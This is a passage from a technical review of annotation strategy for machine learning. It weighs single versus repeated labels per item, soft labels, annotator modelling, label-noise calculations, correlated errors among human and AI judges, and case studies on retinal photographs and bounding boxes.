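Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting the probabilities of a model trained on single labels. They used temperature scaling, which makes every prediction less confident by the same factor, and chose the factor so that the model's average uncertainty matched that of people. In a test with a larger training set, this lowered KL divergence from 0.799 to 0.324, compared with 0.180 for training that ended with ten-label items. This single adjustment, which a project could set with a small sample of repeated labels, achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement. However, it made the model less certain even about clear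 items and left its top answers unchanged, whereas training on the ten-label items raised accuracy from 60.4% to 69.1%.

In a smaller test, using 5, 10 or 20 labels on the repeated items made no meaningful difference, so five labels per item were enough to get any benefit from repetition. In another, with a budget of 1,000 labels, 500 SNLI items labeled twice gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for 1,000 items labeled once. With 500 test items, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the single labels again came from the ordinary training data, this comparison has the same problem as the larger one. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that repeated labels are always better, since models benefit from varied items.

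They also found a gain on a second task, listing the types that describe a person or thing in a sentence. With 500 labels, the F1 score rose from 15.4 to 16.8 when they labeled 300 items, 200 of them with two labels, instead of 500 items with one label each. But in this task the second label was another correct type, such as "artist" after "musician," rather than a second opinion on the same question, so the model learned that the two types go together.

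### More labels or more cases

In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) made a stronger recommendation for repetition: annotation projects should increase the number of labels per item instead of the number of items. However, their goal was to analyze the votes, and they did not train a model to read the sentences.

Researchers applied a relative of the Dawid-Skene model to the 1,514 SNLI items in ChaosNLI. Like Dawid-Skene, the model assumes one true class per item, but it gives all annotators the same confusion matrix. The researchers estimated the model's probabilities and calculated which class each combination of votes indicates. They then repeated the analysis on random samples of different sizes to see how much the boundaries between the classes moved.

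The main designs form pairs with equal label budgets. With 5,000 labels, the boundaries varied noticeably when 50 items had 100 labels each, but their average was close to the result from the full data. When 1,000 items had five labels each, the estimates were unstable. With 25,000 labels, the gap between the paired designs was smaller, and 1,000 items with 25 labels each gave fairly stable boundaries.

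This method probably needs many labels per item because it has to recognize the typical voting pattern of each class, and five votes give only a rough idea of an item's pattern. A classifier can use the words in the sentences to recognize similar items, but Gruber and colleagues left that information out. Their result applies to projects that study annotators' votes, and it doesn't contradict the evidence that single labels train better classifiers.

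Assuming that each item has one true class also fits poorly with the aim of preserving disagreement. Gruber and colleagues give the example of an item with 60 votes for neutral and 40 for contradiction. Their model assigns it to contradiction because truly neutral items rarely get so many contradiction votes. With their estimated probabilities, contradiction gets a probability of nearly 1, so the result no longer shows the 60–40 split. They argue that assuming one class is only a way to measure the evidence for each answer. For an item that really has two answers, a soft label describes the split more directly.

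### Learning how each annotator answers

Recent work often tries to predict each annotator's answers, not only the overall division among them. In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, teams predicted each item's soft label, the answer each annotator gave, or both. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four data sets.

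The three best systems overall first predicted each annotator's answers and then combined the predictions into soft labels. One of them, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a large language model ten earlier answers from an annotator and had it predict that person's next answer. The winning system also relied on examples of each annotator's past answers. It gained almost nothing from information about age, gender or nationality, although demographic information did help one smaller model.

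The table gives the lowest error in predicting individual answers, next to the error of always guessing the most common answer. The error measures differ between data sets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Items | Average labels per item | Average labels per annotator | Lowest error | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 4.5 | 37 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
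| Irony in nine languages | 18,778 | 5.0 | 186 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases | 500 | 4.0 | 500 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| NLI | 500 | 3.9 | 483 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than the simple guess. The largest improvements came on the two data sets in which the same four people labeled everything. Those annotators had also written explanations, which the systems used, so the number of labels per person isn't the only possible reason for the improvements.

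The competition didn't compare budgets, and its results don't clearly favor many labels per item. A model that learns how each annotator answers needs many labels from each person, but those labels can be on different items. A project could therefore collect them with K = 1 if it recorded who gave each label, and use repeated labels only to check the predicted distributions. The organizers acknowledge that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict new annotators' labels.

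### Telling ambiguity from error

A soft label preserves mistakes along with legitimate disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted the causes of disagreement in NLI into ten categories. Some involved uncertainty about what a sentence meant, while others came from annotators' biases or the design of the task. Researchers who want to keep the first kind and remove the second need more information than the votes provide.

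A project can ask annotators to explain their answers. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) found that annotators gave legitimate reasons for labels that differed from the original ones. The explanations also revealed disagreement that votes alone don't show, because on 16 items, about 13% of the data set, people chose the same label for very different reasons.

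People can find plausible reasons for an answer they gave carelessly, so an explanation doesn't rule out a mistake. VariErr, the NLI data set in the 2025 competition, therefore includes a second round of annotation. Four annotators first labeled 500 items and explained their choices, which produced 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own. A label is probably an error if the annotator who gave it rejects it on reflection, and probably a legitimate reading otherwise.

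This is a more convincing test than a vote, but it takes a lot of annotation work. The second round took 7,732 judgments, bringing the total for both rounds to about 19 per item, plus the time spent writing. Four annotators are also too few to give a good estimate of how common each legitimate reading is. A project might use it on a sample to learn which kinds of disagreement to expect.

A language model may be able to supply some of the explanations. One team in the competition had a model write 128 explanations for each item and measured how much those explanations conflicted, on the theory that explanations of an ambiguous item should not imply one another. The system tied for first place in predicting soft labels on the NLI data, with an error of 0.308, compared with 0.595 for always predicting the most common distribution. This is good evidence that conflicting explanations help predict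 disagreement, but not that the system can identify which individual labels are errors.

Asking the same person again is a simpler way to separate slips from differences of opinion. Suppose annotators have settled opinions on a two-way question but slip 10% of the time. Each will then give the same answer twice 82% of the time. If opinions on the item divide 70 to 30, two different people will agree only 55% of the time. They would agree 82% of the time if everyone held the same opinion, so slips can't explain most of the disagreement.

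The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer. It also can't identify repeated mistakes, such as those of an annotator who has misunderstood "neutral" and misuses it consistently. Someone who sees both readings of the parachute item, meanwhile, may change answers without making a mistake. Repeat judgments measure how much disagreement is stable, but explanations are still needed to tell whether the stable part is legitimate.

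*From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a statistical test of whether one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator fits the data better. The test can help a project choose between majority answers and soft labels for a whole task, but it can't show whether a particular minority answer is reasonable. Someone still has to read the item to judge that.

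## Whether the learning method can average out label errors

For items with a right answer, the experiments with decision trees favored several labels per item, while most experiments with neural networks favored one. The results differed even when items were free, mainly because some learning methods average out a wrong label using the labels of similar items, while others reproduce it.

### What a random error costs

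Suppose each label on a two-way question is wrong with probability e, regardless of the item. A model that is wrong on a share R of items disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong:

disagreement with the labels = R × (1 − e) + (1 − R) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × R

As long as e is below 0.5, a more accurate model disagrees with fewer labels. Random errors therefore don't change which model looks best, but they shrink the measured differences between models. At e = 0.3, a model that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 34% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 20% disagrees with 38%, so a gap of ten percentage points shrinks to four.

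A learner that picks the model with the fewest training mistakes can easily confuse two models that look so similar. Its excess error, the amount by which it falls short of the best model of its type, grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e). Khetan and colleagues prove an upper limit of this form for training on N items with one label each:

excess error ≤ C / (1 − 2e) × (√(V / N) + √(log(1/δ) / N))

As before, C is a constant, V measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. Since N appears under a square root, making up for the factor 1 / (1 − 2e) takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many items. N items with noisy labels are therefore worth about

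N × (1 − 2e)²

items with perfect labels. At e = 0.3, each noisy item is worth 0.16 of a clean one, so 12,000 of them are worth about 1,920.

### One label each compared with a vote

A majority vote raises the accuracy of an item's label from p to q but uses K labels to do so. The value of each label, measured in clean items, is then

value per label = (2q − 1)² / K

| Accuracy of one label (p) | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 9 |
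|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| 0.7 | 0.160 | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.209 | 0.156 | 0.103 |
| 0.9 | 0.640 | 0.297 | 0.193 | 0.111 |

Single labeling gives the highest value in every row. With the running example's budget of 12,000 labels and p = 0.7, it is equivalent to 1,920 clean items, compared with about 1,290 for a vote of three and 1,090 for a vote of five.

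The same is true at every p above 0.5. For K = 3, dividing the value of a label in a vote by the value of a single label gives

(3 − (2p − 1)²)² / 12

This ratio is never above 0.75. It falls from 0.73 at p = 0.6 to 0.46 at p = 0.9, so voting wastes the most when annotators are accurate. The two designs are closer when annotators are less accurate, and a smaller departure from the assumptions can then change which one is better.

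With more than two possible answers, single labels can be useful even when p is below 0.5, as long as the right answer is the most common.

### The 0.825 threshold

Khetan and colleagues' theorem appears to contradict the table, because it favors single labeling only when p is at least 0.825. At K = 1, its upper bound on the excess error contains the factor 1 / (2p − 1)², which is 6.25 at p = 0.7. The upper bound for training on raw labels contains only 1 / (2p − 1), which is 2.5.

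The larger factor applies to the second round of their algorithm, which weights each possible answer by its probability. Suppose all annotators have an accuracy of 0.7 and the algorithm has estimated this correctly. A model then gets a penalty of 0.3 instead of 0 when it agrees with a label, and 0.7 instead of 1 when it disagrees. This changes every model's average penalty in the same way, so their ranking doesn't change. Training on the weighted labels would therefore select the same model as training on the raw ones, and the smaller limit applies to both.

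For a majority vote of three, the corresponding factor is √3 / 0.568, or 3.05, which is higher than 2.5. The threshold of 0.825 therefore seems to come from a loose bound rather than the problem itself. Upper bounds can't prove which design has the lower error, but the researchers' experiments support this conclusion, since single labeling was best at much lower accuracies.

The algorithm helps when annotators differ. Suppose half of them are always right and the other half guess on a two-way question, so that p = 0.75. If the project can't tell them apart, a single label is worth 0.25 of a clean item, and each label in a vote of three is worth 0.16. If it can identify the guessers, it can ignore their labels and keep the rest, which are all correct. The average value over all labels is then 0.5, so identifying careless annotators can help more than any choice of K.

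### Why decision trees favored repetition

In the mushroom experiments at p = 0.6, the tree trained on 500 items with ten labels each was better than the tree trained on 5,000 items with one label each. This calculation implies the opposite. With free items and 5,000 labels, single labeling gives the equivalent of 200 clean items, while ten labels per item give the equivalent of 109.

The limited supply of mushrooms explains only part of repeated labeling's advantage. Single labeling had the equivalent of 228 clean items when it ran out of new ones to label, while repeated labeling eventually reached the equivalent of about 436. At that point almost any learning method would benefit from the additional labels. But repeated labeling was already ahead at 5,000 labels, when single labeling still had new items to use.

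A flat learning curve alone can't explain the reversal either. If a model has learned nearly all it can, and it averages out label errors, both designs will bring it close to the same final accuracy. The choice of K should then make little difference, as Shimizu and Wakabayashi found with their largest budget for handwritten digits. Repeated labeling does better on a flat curve only if wrong labels keep lowering accuracy as the number of items grows.

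This can happen with a nearest-neighbor classifier. In its simplest form, it gives a new item the label of the most similar training item. Even if the two items always have the same true answer, the prediction is wrong whenever the training item's label is wrong. Labeling more items doesn't help, because the classifier still copies one label. Another version takes a majority vote over the labels of all similar items. The table compares the two versions at p = 0.7, assuming the budget provides 15 labels for items similar to the new one.

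| Labels per item | Similar items | Error when copying the nearest item | Error when voting over similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 3 | 16.3% | 7.1% |

The same labels favor K = 5 for the first version and K = 1 for the second.

A decision tree falls between the two. It combines the labels of all training items in a group, but some groups may be small. It also chooses the questions that define the groups by how well they separate the training labels. When 40% of the labels are wrong, some questions will separate them well by chance, and the tree will treat errors as a pattern. This explanation fits the results, though Ipeirotis and colleagues didn't test it by training other kinds of model on the same labels.

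Lin and colleagues generally prefer single labels, but in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* they say that worker accuracy, the budget and the expressiveness of the classifier can make relabeling worthwhile. An expressive classifier can draw complicated boundaries between answers. A classifier that can only separate toxic from acceptable comments with a straight line can't make an exception for one wrong label among many right ones. A more expressive classifier can fit such errors, and cleaner labels leave fewer of them to fit.

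Whether a learning method can average out label errors depends on more than its expressiveness. In Khetan and colleagues' tests, their algorithm worked best with one label per item, even though the neural networks it trained were far more expressive than a straight line. A network that could memorize its training labels may still learn the common patterns first, so the length of training also matters.

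### Keeping all the labels or voting first

A project that already has several labels per item can train on all of them instead of on the majority answer. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out when this helps. In their model, a straight boundary separates positive items from negative ones, and all annotators share it. An item on the boundary divides annotators evenly. A link function gives the probability of a positive label at each distance from the boundary. In the simplest case, it is the logistic function:

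probability of a positive label = 1 / (1 + exp(−signed distance × scale))

The direction of the boundary determines which answer the trained model gives, and the scale determines how confident the model is. Cheng and colleagues studied how precisely logistic regression recovers both when the number of items is very large.

The variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/K if the project keeps all the labels and the link function is right. With a majority vote, it falls only as 1/√K. A vote gives useful information about the boundary only when its outcome is in doubt. As K grows, the outcome stays in doubt only for items closer and closer to the boundary, and their share of the data falls as 1/√K.

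These rates apply when the number of items stays the same. Under a fixed budget with free items, N equals B / K, so each variance has to be multiplied by K, as in the last column of the table.

| Labels used | Link function | Variance when N is fixed | Variance when the budget is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Right | Falls as 1/K | Does not depend on K |
| All | Wrong | Stops falling | Eventually grows in proportion to K |
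| Majority vote | Right or wrong | Falls as 1/√K | Grows as √K |

With the right link function, a project that keeps all its labels gets an equally precise estimate from a fixed number of labels whether it collects one per item or several. In the other two cases, repetition makes the estimate less precise. Single labeling is therefore never worse in this model if items are free, which agrees with the (1 − 2e)² calculation. Cheng and colleagues don't make this comparison because they hold the number of items fixed.

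### When voting is more robust

Voting can still be the better use of labels that a project already has. Suppose annotators press the wrong key 10% of the time, even on obvious insults. The probability of the right label then levels off at 0.9, whereas the logistic function approaches 1. For a wrong link function like this, the variance with all labels has the form

variance = (link error + label noise / K) / N

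Only the second term shrinks as K grows. A majority vote would remove most of these slips on the obvious items, so the variance under voting keeps falling. With enough labels per item, voting does better than keeping every label.

The advantage of keeping all the labels over voting also depends on how many items are close to the boundary. Voting is nearly as efficient when most items divide annotators almost evenly, but less so when few do. In extreme cases, additional votes make the estimate worse even when the labels are free, because almost no contradictory labels remain near the boundary after voting. Many different boundaries then fit the data perfectly, and logistic regression becomes unstable.

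Cheng and colleagues also show how a project could get both efficiency and robustness. It can make a first estimate of the boundary, use that estimate to learn the link function from the data, and then retrain on all the labels. If the estimated link function becomes accurate as the data grow, the variance again falls as 1/K. Good estimates of each annotator's reliability have the same effect.

The model's most restrictive assumption is that all annotators draw the line between toxic and acceptable in the same place, though their accuracy may differ. The results therefore don't apply to a pool in which some people count all sarcasm as toxic and others don't.

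### Voting makes a model overconfident

Majority voting can also make a model overconfident. If 70% of annotators consider a comment toxic, a majority vote of 15 annotators will label it toxic with probability 0.95. A model trained on many such votes learns to predict 95%, although only 70% of people would agree. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the estimated scale grows in proportion to √K, so the overconfidence gets worse as the project collects more labels per item, although the trained model's answers can remain correct.

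Someone who knows K and the link function could correct for this. Cheng and colleagues prove that no one can recover the correct scale from the majority answers without that knowledge, because different combinations of scale, link function and K produce the same data. A project that publishes only majority answers therefore discards information that later users can't reconstruct. Keeping the individual labels costs almost nothing, and anyone can still take a majority vote later.

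The researchers tested these predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from Mechanical Turk workers. They used a pretrained network to turn each photograph into 25 numbers, then trained logistic regression on 1 to 35 labels per photograph. Models trained on all the individual labels predicted the workers' answers more accurately and were better calibrated than models trained on the majority vote.

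On CIFAR-10H, the two methods performed almost equally at first, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. When the researchers kept only 441 images with at most 90% agreement, training on all the labels was again better. Projects with mostly easy items will therefore probably see little difference.

In a third test, simulated annotators labeled CIFAR-10 images. Training on all the labels beat majority voting, the Dawid-Skene method and another method that also estimates each item's difficulty. However, the researchers gave the training method the correct link function, an advantage that real projects rarely have. Among the methods that combined labels before training, those that kept their estimated probabilities did better than those that reduced them to one answer.

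### Conflicting advice about noisy labels

In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) also compared separate labels with combined ones. They recommend keeping labels separate when the labels are noisy or each item has few of them, and combining them when the labels are accurate or each item has many.

This is plausible given how voting changes the error rate. On a two-way question, a vote among three labels cuts an error rate of 20% to 10.4%, but cuts 40% only to 35.2%. A vote among 25 labels cuts 40% to 15.4%. Results on a small set of German credit data followed this pattern when 40% of the labels were wrong. With three labels per item, separate labels gave higher accuracy than voting (68.25% against 65.75%), but with 25 labels, voting gave higher accuracy (71.75% against 64.75%).

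The theoretical argument is less convincing. Wei and colleagues compare upper bounds on the excess error in which every wrong label adds lasting error. But if label errors are random and equally likely in both directions, they don't change which model has the lowest error. The point at which the recommendation changes may depend on the bound, as with the 0.825 threshold.

Wei and colleagues also used two sets of real labels. In CIFAR-10N, each image has three labels, and about 18% of the labels are wrong. With ordinary training, separate labels gave 89.77% accuracy, compared with 89.52% for majority voting. A test of this difference across three training methods gave a p-value of 0.71, which means that a difference at least this large would occur 71% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Wei and colleagues read p-values above 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, which is backward.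 Their data don't show that separate labels are better on CIFAR-10N.

The evidence for voting is stronger when labels are accurate. On CIFAR-10H with 49 labels per image, training on voted labels gave accuracy 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher than training on separate labels, depending on the training method. The difference was statistically significant across the settings with 15 or more labels. But Peterson and colleagues found that soft labels raised accuracy by one percentage point over the official labels on the same images. For ordinary training, a soft label is equivalent to a set of separate labels. Effects of a point or two may therefore depend on the details of training.

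Cheng and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice about noise, because in their model voting loses the least on the noisiest problems. "Noise" refers to different things in the two papers. In Cheng and colleagues' model, annotators disagree because an item is close to the boundary, so a split vote shows where the boundary lies, and voting discards that information. In many of Wei and colleagues' simulations, every item has the same error rate, so a split vote is mostly due to chance, and voting discards little besides errors. A team can tell which description fits its data by checking whether split votes are concentrated on items that look borderline.

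Both papers compared ways to use the same labels on the same items, and neither held the labeling budget fixed. Their results can guide how to train a model on existing repeated labels, but they don't show that a project should collect repeated labels.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The model usually represents similar sentences in similar ways from the start, so it needs fewer labels to learn a task and may be able to average out label errors early in training.

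Shimizu and Wakabayashi's BERT scores, which stayed mostly flat from K = 1 to K = 20, support this. By the (1 − 2e)² calculation, with two possible answers and p = 0.9, spending the budget on single labels is worth almost 13 times as many clean items as spending it on 20 labels per item. If such a large difference hardly affected the scores, BERT must have needed only a small part of the data. In Chen and colleagues' tests with real labels, which are closer to most projects, the errors left by single labeling did less harm than losing two-thirds of the items.

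These models can still memorize wrong labels, which is why Chen and colleagues stopped training early. More than half of the sentiment labels that then disagreed most with the model's predictions were wrong, so the model had evidently not memorized those errors. The result doesn't show what would have happened with longer training.

Systematic errors are harder to tolerate than random ones. If 20% of labels on a question with two possible answers are wrong at random, a project needs about 2.8 times as many items to compensate. If annotators instead misread the same kind of comment every time, and such comments make up 20% of the data, a model that learns their answers perfectly will be right only 80% of the time, and labeling more items won't help because the new labels will contain the same mistake.

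A fine-tuned model may also quickly adopt the habits of a new group of annotators. When Zhang and colleagues ended RoBERTa's training with ten-label ChaosNLI items, its agreement with the new majority answers on MNLI items rose by almost nine percentage points, while its agreement with the original answers fell from 67.0% to 64.6%. The fall could be due to chance, and on SNLI items agreement with both sets of answers rose. Still, the much larger gain on the new answers suggests that a small set of labels can strongly influence a model when it comes last in training, whether those labels are better than the earlier ones or only different.

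BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than the language models that developers fine-tune in 2026. A larger model may recognize similar items more reliably, which would help it average out errors, but it can also memorize more. So the older results don't show how many errors a current model will tolerate.

A team can test whether its model memorizes label errors by putting wrong labels on 500 training items whose answers an expert has checked, then fine-tuning the model on the full data set. If the model still gives the right answer on most of the 500, it is averaging out random errors. If it repeats the wrong labels, the team can try shorter training before paying for second labels. The test doesn't detect mistakes that most annotators share, because the model could learn those without memorizing any single item.

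## Whether items are expensive and annotators make the same mistakes

In most of the comparisons so far, items are free and annotators err independently. The best K changes when either condition fails. Expensive items are a reason to label each one several times, while mistakes that annotators share make every repeated label less useful.

### The best K when items cost money

The decision tree simulations fixed K in advance, but for a project that wants to estimate a mean, survey statisticians have a formula for the best K. If the budget B is measured in labels, it pays for N = B / (c + K) items, and the variance of the mean becomes

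variance = (between + within / K) × (c + K) / B

A higher K reduces the first factor and increases the second. Their product is smallest at

K = √(c × within / between)

Suppose an item costs as much as 20 labels and the within-item variance is 1.25 times the between-item variance. The best K is then √(20 × 1.25) = 5. If an item costs the same as one label and the within-item variance is 4 times the between-item variance, the best K is √(1 × 4) = 2. The table shows the variance in both cases, relative to single labeling with the same budget.

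| K | c = 20, variance ratio 1.25 | c = 1, variance ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.54 |

With the expensive items, five labels reduce the variance by a third, and three labels do almost as well. With the cheaper items, repeated labeling reduces it by at most 10%, and five labels are worse than one. A second label is worth buying only if c times the variance ratio is greater than 2.

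A project can estimate the ratio by collecting two labels per item on a small sample. If labels are 0 or 1, the within-item variance is half the rate at which two annotators disagree. Suppose annotators mark 30% of comments as toxic, and two annotators disagree on 20% of all comments. The total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, of which 0.10 is within items and 0.11 is between items. At c = 20, the best K is about 4.

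The formula assumes that the items are a random sample, that labels on the same item are independent draws, and that every label costs the same. It also minimizes the error of a mean, which is a different goal from training an accurate model.

A team that trains on majority votes can adapt the earlier calculation that converts noisy labels into clean items. An item with K labels counts as (2q − 1)² clean items, where q is the accuracy of the vote. It costs c + K, where c is the cost of the unlabeled item and the price of one label is the unit. When each label is correct with probability p = 0.7, three labels per item become better than one once an item costs about as much as a label. At p = 0.9, the item has to cost about four times as much as a label. The calculation applies to learning methods that average out random errors, so expensive items can justify repeated labeling even for those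 methods.

### Long items make labels expensive too

Much of the cost of a long item, such as a legal contract or a pair of long chatbot answers, is labeling cost, because every annotator has to read it. Suppose a project pays $20 to obtain each document and $1 for each quick judgment, so c is 20. If the documents are so long that each judgment costs $20, c falls to 1. With a variance ratio of 1.25, the best K falls from 5 to 1.

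Only costs that the project pays once per item, such as the cost of taking a medical scan or extracting a product's details from a web page, raise c. A project could pay someone to summarize each contract once and have annotators read the summary. That would make labels cheaper and repetition more attractive, but an error in the summary could mislead every annotator in the same way.

### What correlated votes are worth

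Let r be the correlation between two annotators' errors. It is 0 if one annotator's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always err on the same items. When K annotators have equal error rates and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K times that of a single annotator. With independent errors it would be 1 / K. K votes are therefore worth

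independent votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

At r = 0.3, five votes are equivalent to 5 / 2.2 = 2.3 independent votes. As K grows, the equivalent number approaches 1 / r, so more votes can't raise it above 3.3.

| Correlation r | 3 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Before crowdsourcing existed, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with related errors provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

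The formula describes the variance of an average. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose every annotator mislabels the same 10% of photographs, and annotators err independently on 20% of the others. One label is right 72% of the time, r is 0.29, and by the formula five votes are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. A majority of five is right 84.8% of the time, but even a very large panel can't exceed 90%.

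Voting can do worse than that. In the earlier example with easy and misleading items, r is 0.375, so five votes are nominally equivalent to 2.0 independent labels, yet the majority was right less often than a single label.

Shared mistakes weaken the case for repetition without making single labels any more accurate.

### How strongly errors are correlated

Recent measurements come mainly from AI judges, language models that label items in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families label 1,000 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculated that this figure would have been about 0.02% if the errors had been independent.

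Human labels looked more independent. On the three ChaosNLI collections, ten labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between annotators' errors. However, the study defined the correct answer as the majority label of 100 people from the same pool. If most of them misread an item, their mistake counted as correct, so the true correlation may be higher.

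A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was worth only about 2.6 votes but was more accurate than every individual judge. In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the best single model roughly matched the panel on one collection and beat it on the other two.

Judges' accuracy can matter more than their independence. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, each right on 91% to 93% of preference pairs with known answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time. A more varied panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes but was right only 91.5% of the time.

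### Grading photographs of the retina

Doctors screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, by grading photographs of the back of the eye. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to do this grading, using 128,175 photographs from clinics in the United States and India. Each photograph was graded three to seven times, by graders drawn from 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. Screening programs had already taken the photographs, so grading was probably a large part of the cost.

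The researchers used 80% of the photographs for training and the rest as tuning data, on which they compared settings and decided when to stop training. They then varied the number of images and the number of grades separately:

- **Training images:** performance improved until the network had about 60,000 photographs, then leveled off.
- **Grades per training image:** additional grades did not improve performance.
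- **Grades per tuning image:** with one grade instead of an average of 4.5, measured performance fell by 36%.

The second result is stronger evidence against repeated training labels than a fixed-budget comparison would be, because the extra grades didn't help even though they didn't reduce the number of photographs. But the full training set was well past the point where more photographs helped, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra grades would have helped with only a few thousand photographs.

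The tuning experiment changed only the grades used to judge the algorithm. Gulshan and colleagues measured specificity, the share of healthy photographs that the algorithm marks as healthy, at the threshold where it catches 97% of diseased ones. This measure is very sensitive to wrong grades. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 photographs as diseased, but 50 are healthy. A perfect algorithm flags 950 of them, or 95%. To reach 97%, it must also flag 20 of the 50 healthy ones. If those 50 look like any other healthy photographs, the algorithm will flag 40% of all healthy photographs, and its specificity will fall from 100% to 60%.

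Voting and discussion can both reduce such errors. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on 1,958 new photographs. Three retina specialists graded the photographs independently, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

Individually, the specialists caught 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88.1%. It missed 25 of 210 cases, and in 22 of those the majority had found no disease. The consensus isn't an independent standard, because the same three specialists produced it. They also had no reason to discuss photographs on which all three had made the same mistake, so the true number of missed cases may be higher.

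Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions graded the same photographs. A specialist then reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority vote differed from the consensus. The most common cause of disagreement was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which accounted for 36% of the cases. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as marks from dust on the lens, which can look like disease and appear in many photographs from the same camera.

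Given the ophthalmologists' individual error rates, their vote would have missed about 32 of the 210 cases if they had made mistakes independently, and it actually missed 34. Independent mistakes would have produced only one or two false alarms among the 1,600 photographs with mild or no disease, but the vote produced 31. The false alarms were therefore strongly correlated, perhaps because artifacts and borderline cases misled several graders at once. More votes might have caught more of the missed cases, but would have done much less to reduce false alarms.

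Discussion takes far more time than voting, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 development photographs, about 0.22% of the total. They trained a new version of the algorithm on ordinary grades and tuned it on the discussed ones. Its AUC against the specialists' consensus was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for the earlier version. The study shows that a project can combine a large set of ordinary labels with a small set of very carefully checked ones, but not how much the checked ones contributed to the improvement, because the new version also had more training photographs, higher image resolution and a different network.

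### Drawing boxes around objects

Annotators who mark objects in images must decide what each object is and where it ends. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* compared single and repeated labeling on this task under equal budgets. It used one data set of historical document pages, on which annotators agreed closely, and one of chest X-rays, on which radiologists often disagreed about abnormalities.

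The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a model finds and outlines objects. Before training, the researchers merged repeated labels into one set per image.

| Data set | Design | Total image annotations | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,922 images, one annotator each | 1,922 | 42.7 |
| Documents | 966 images, two annotators each | about 1,922 | 41.1 |
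| Documents | 1,922 images, two annotators each | 3,844 | 41.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 15,000 images, one annotator each | 15,000 | 13.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 5,000 images, three annotators each | 15,000 | 13.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 15,000 images, two annotators each | 30,000 | 14.8 |

Under equal budgets, repetition lowered the score on documents and made no difference on X-rays. A second label on every image did help on X-rays, but it doubled the cost. The paper concludes that repeated labels are justified only with training methods that model several annotators. The lack of such methods may plausibly explain why repetition didn't help under equal budgets, but the paper didn't test them, so it doesn't show that they would make repetition worth the money.

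Another experiment on the documents suggests that the choice of annotators may matter more than K. The researchers left out each of four annotator groups in turn. The model scored highest, at 44.1, without the group that had produced 38% of the annotations. Removing any of the others gave scores of 42.4 to 43.1.

### Paying for one better judge

A project can also spend its money on a more accurate annotator. In the earlier example, 10% of photographs fool every ordinary annotator. If a label costs $0.10, ten labels on one photograph cost $1 and give a majority vote that is right 88% of the time. An expert who charges $1 per photograph and is right 95% of the time is the better choice, and no number of ordinary votes can match that accuracy.

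For training, the same dollar could also buy one ordinary label on each of ten photographs. If all the errors were random, those ten labels would be worth 1.9 clean items, compared with 0.8 for one expert label. Cheap labels may therefore improve a model more at first. Once the model has learned what it can from them, their shared mistakes limit its accuracy, and expert labels become more valuable.

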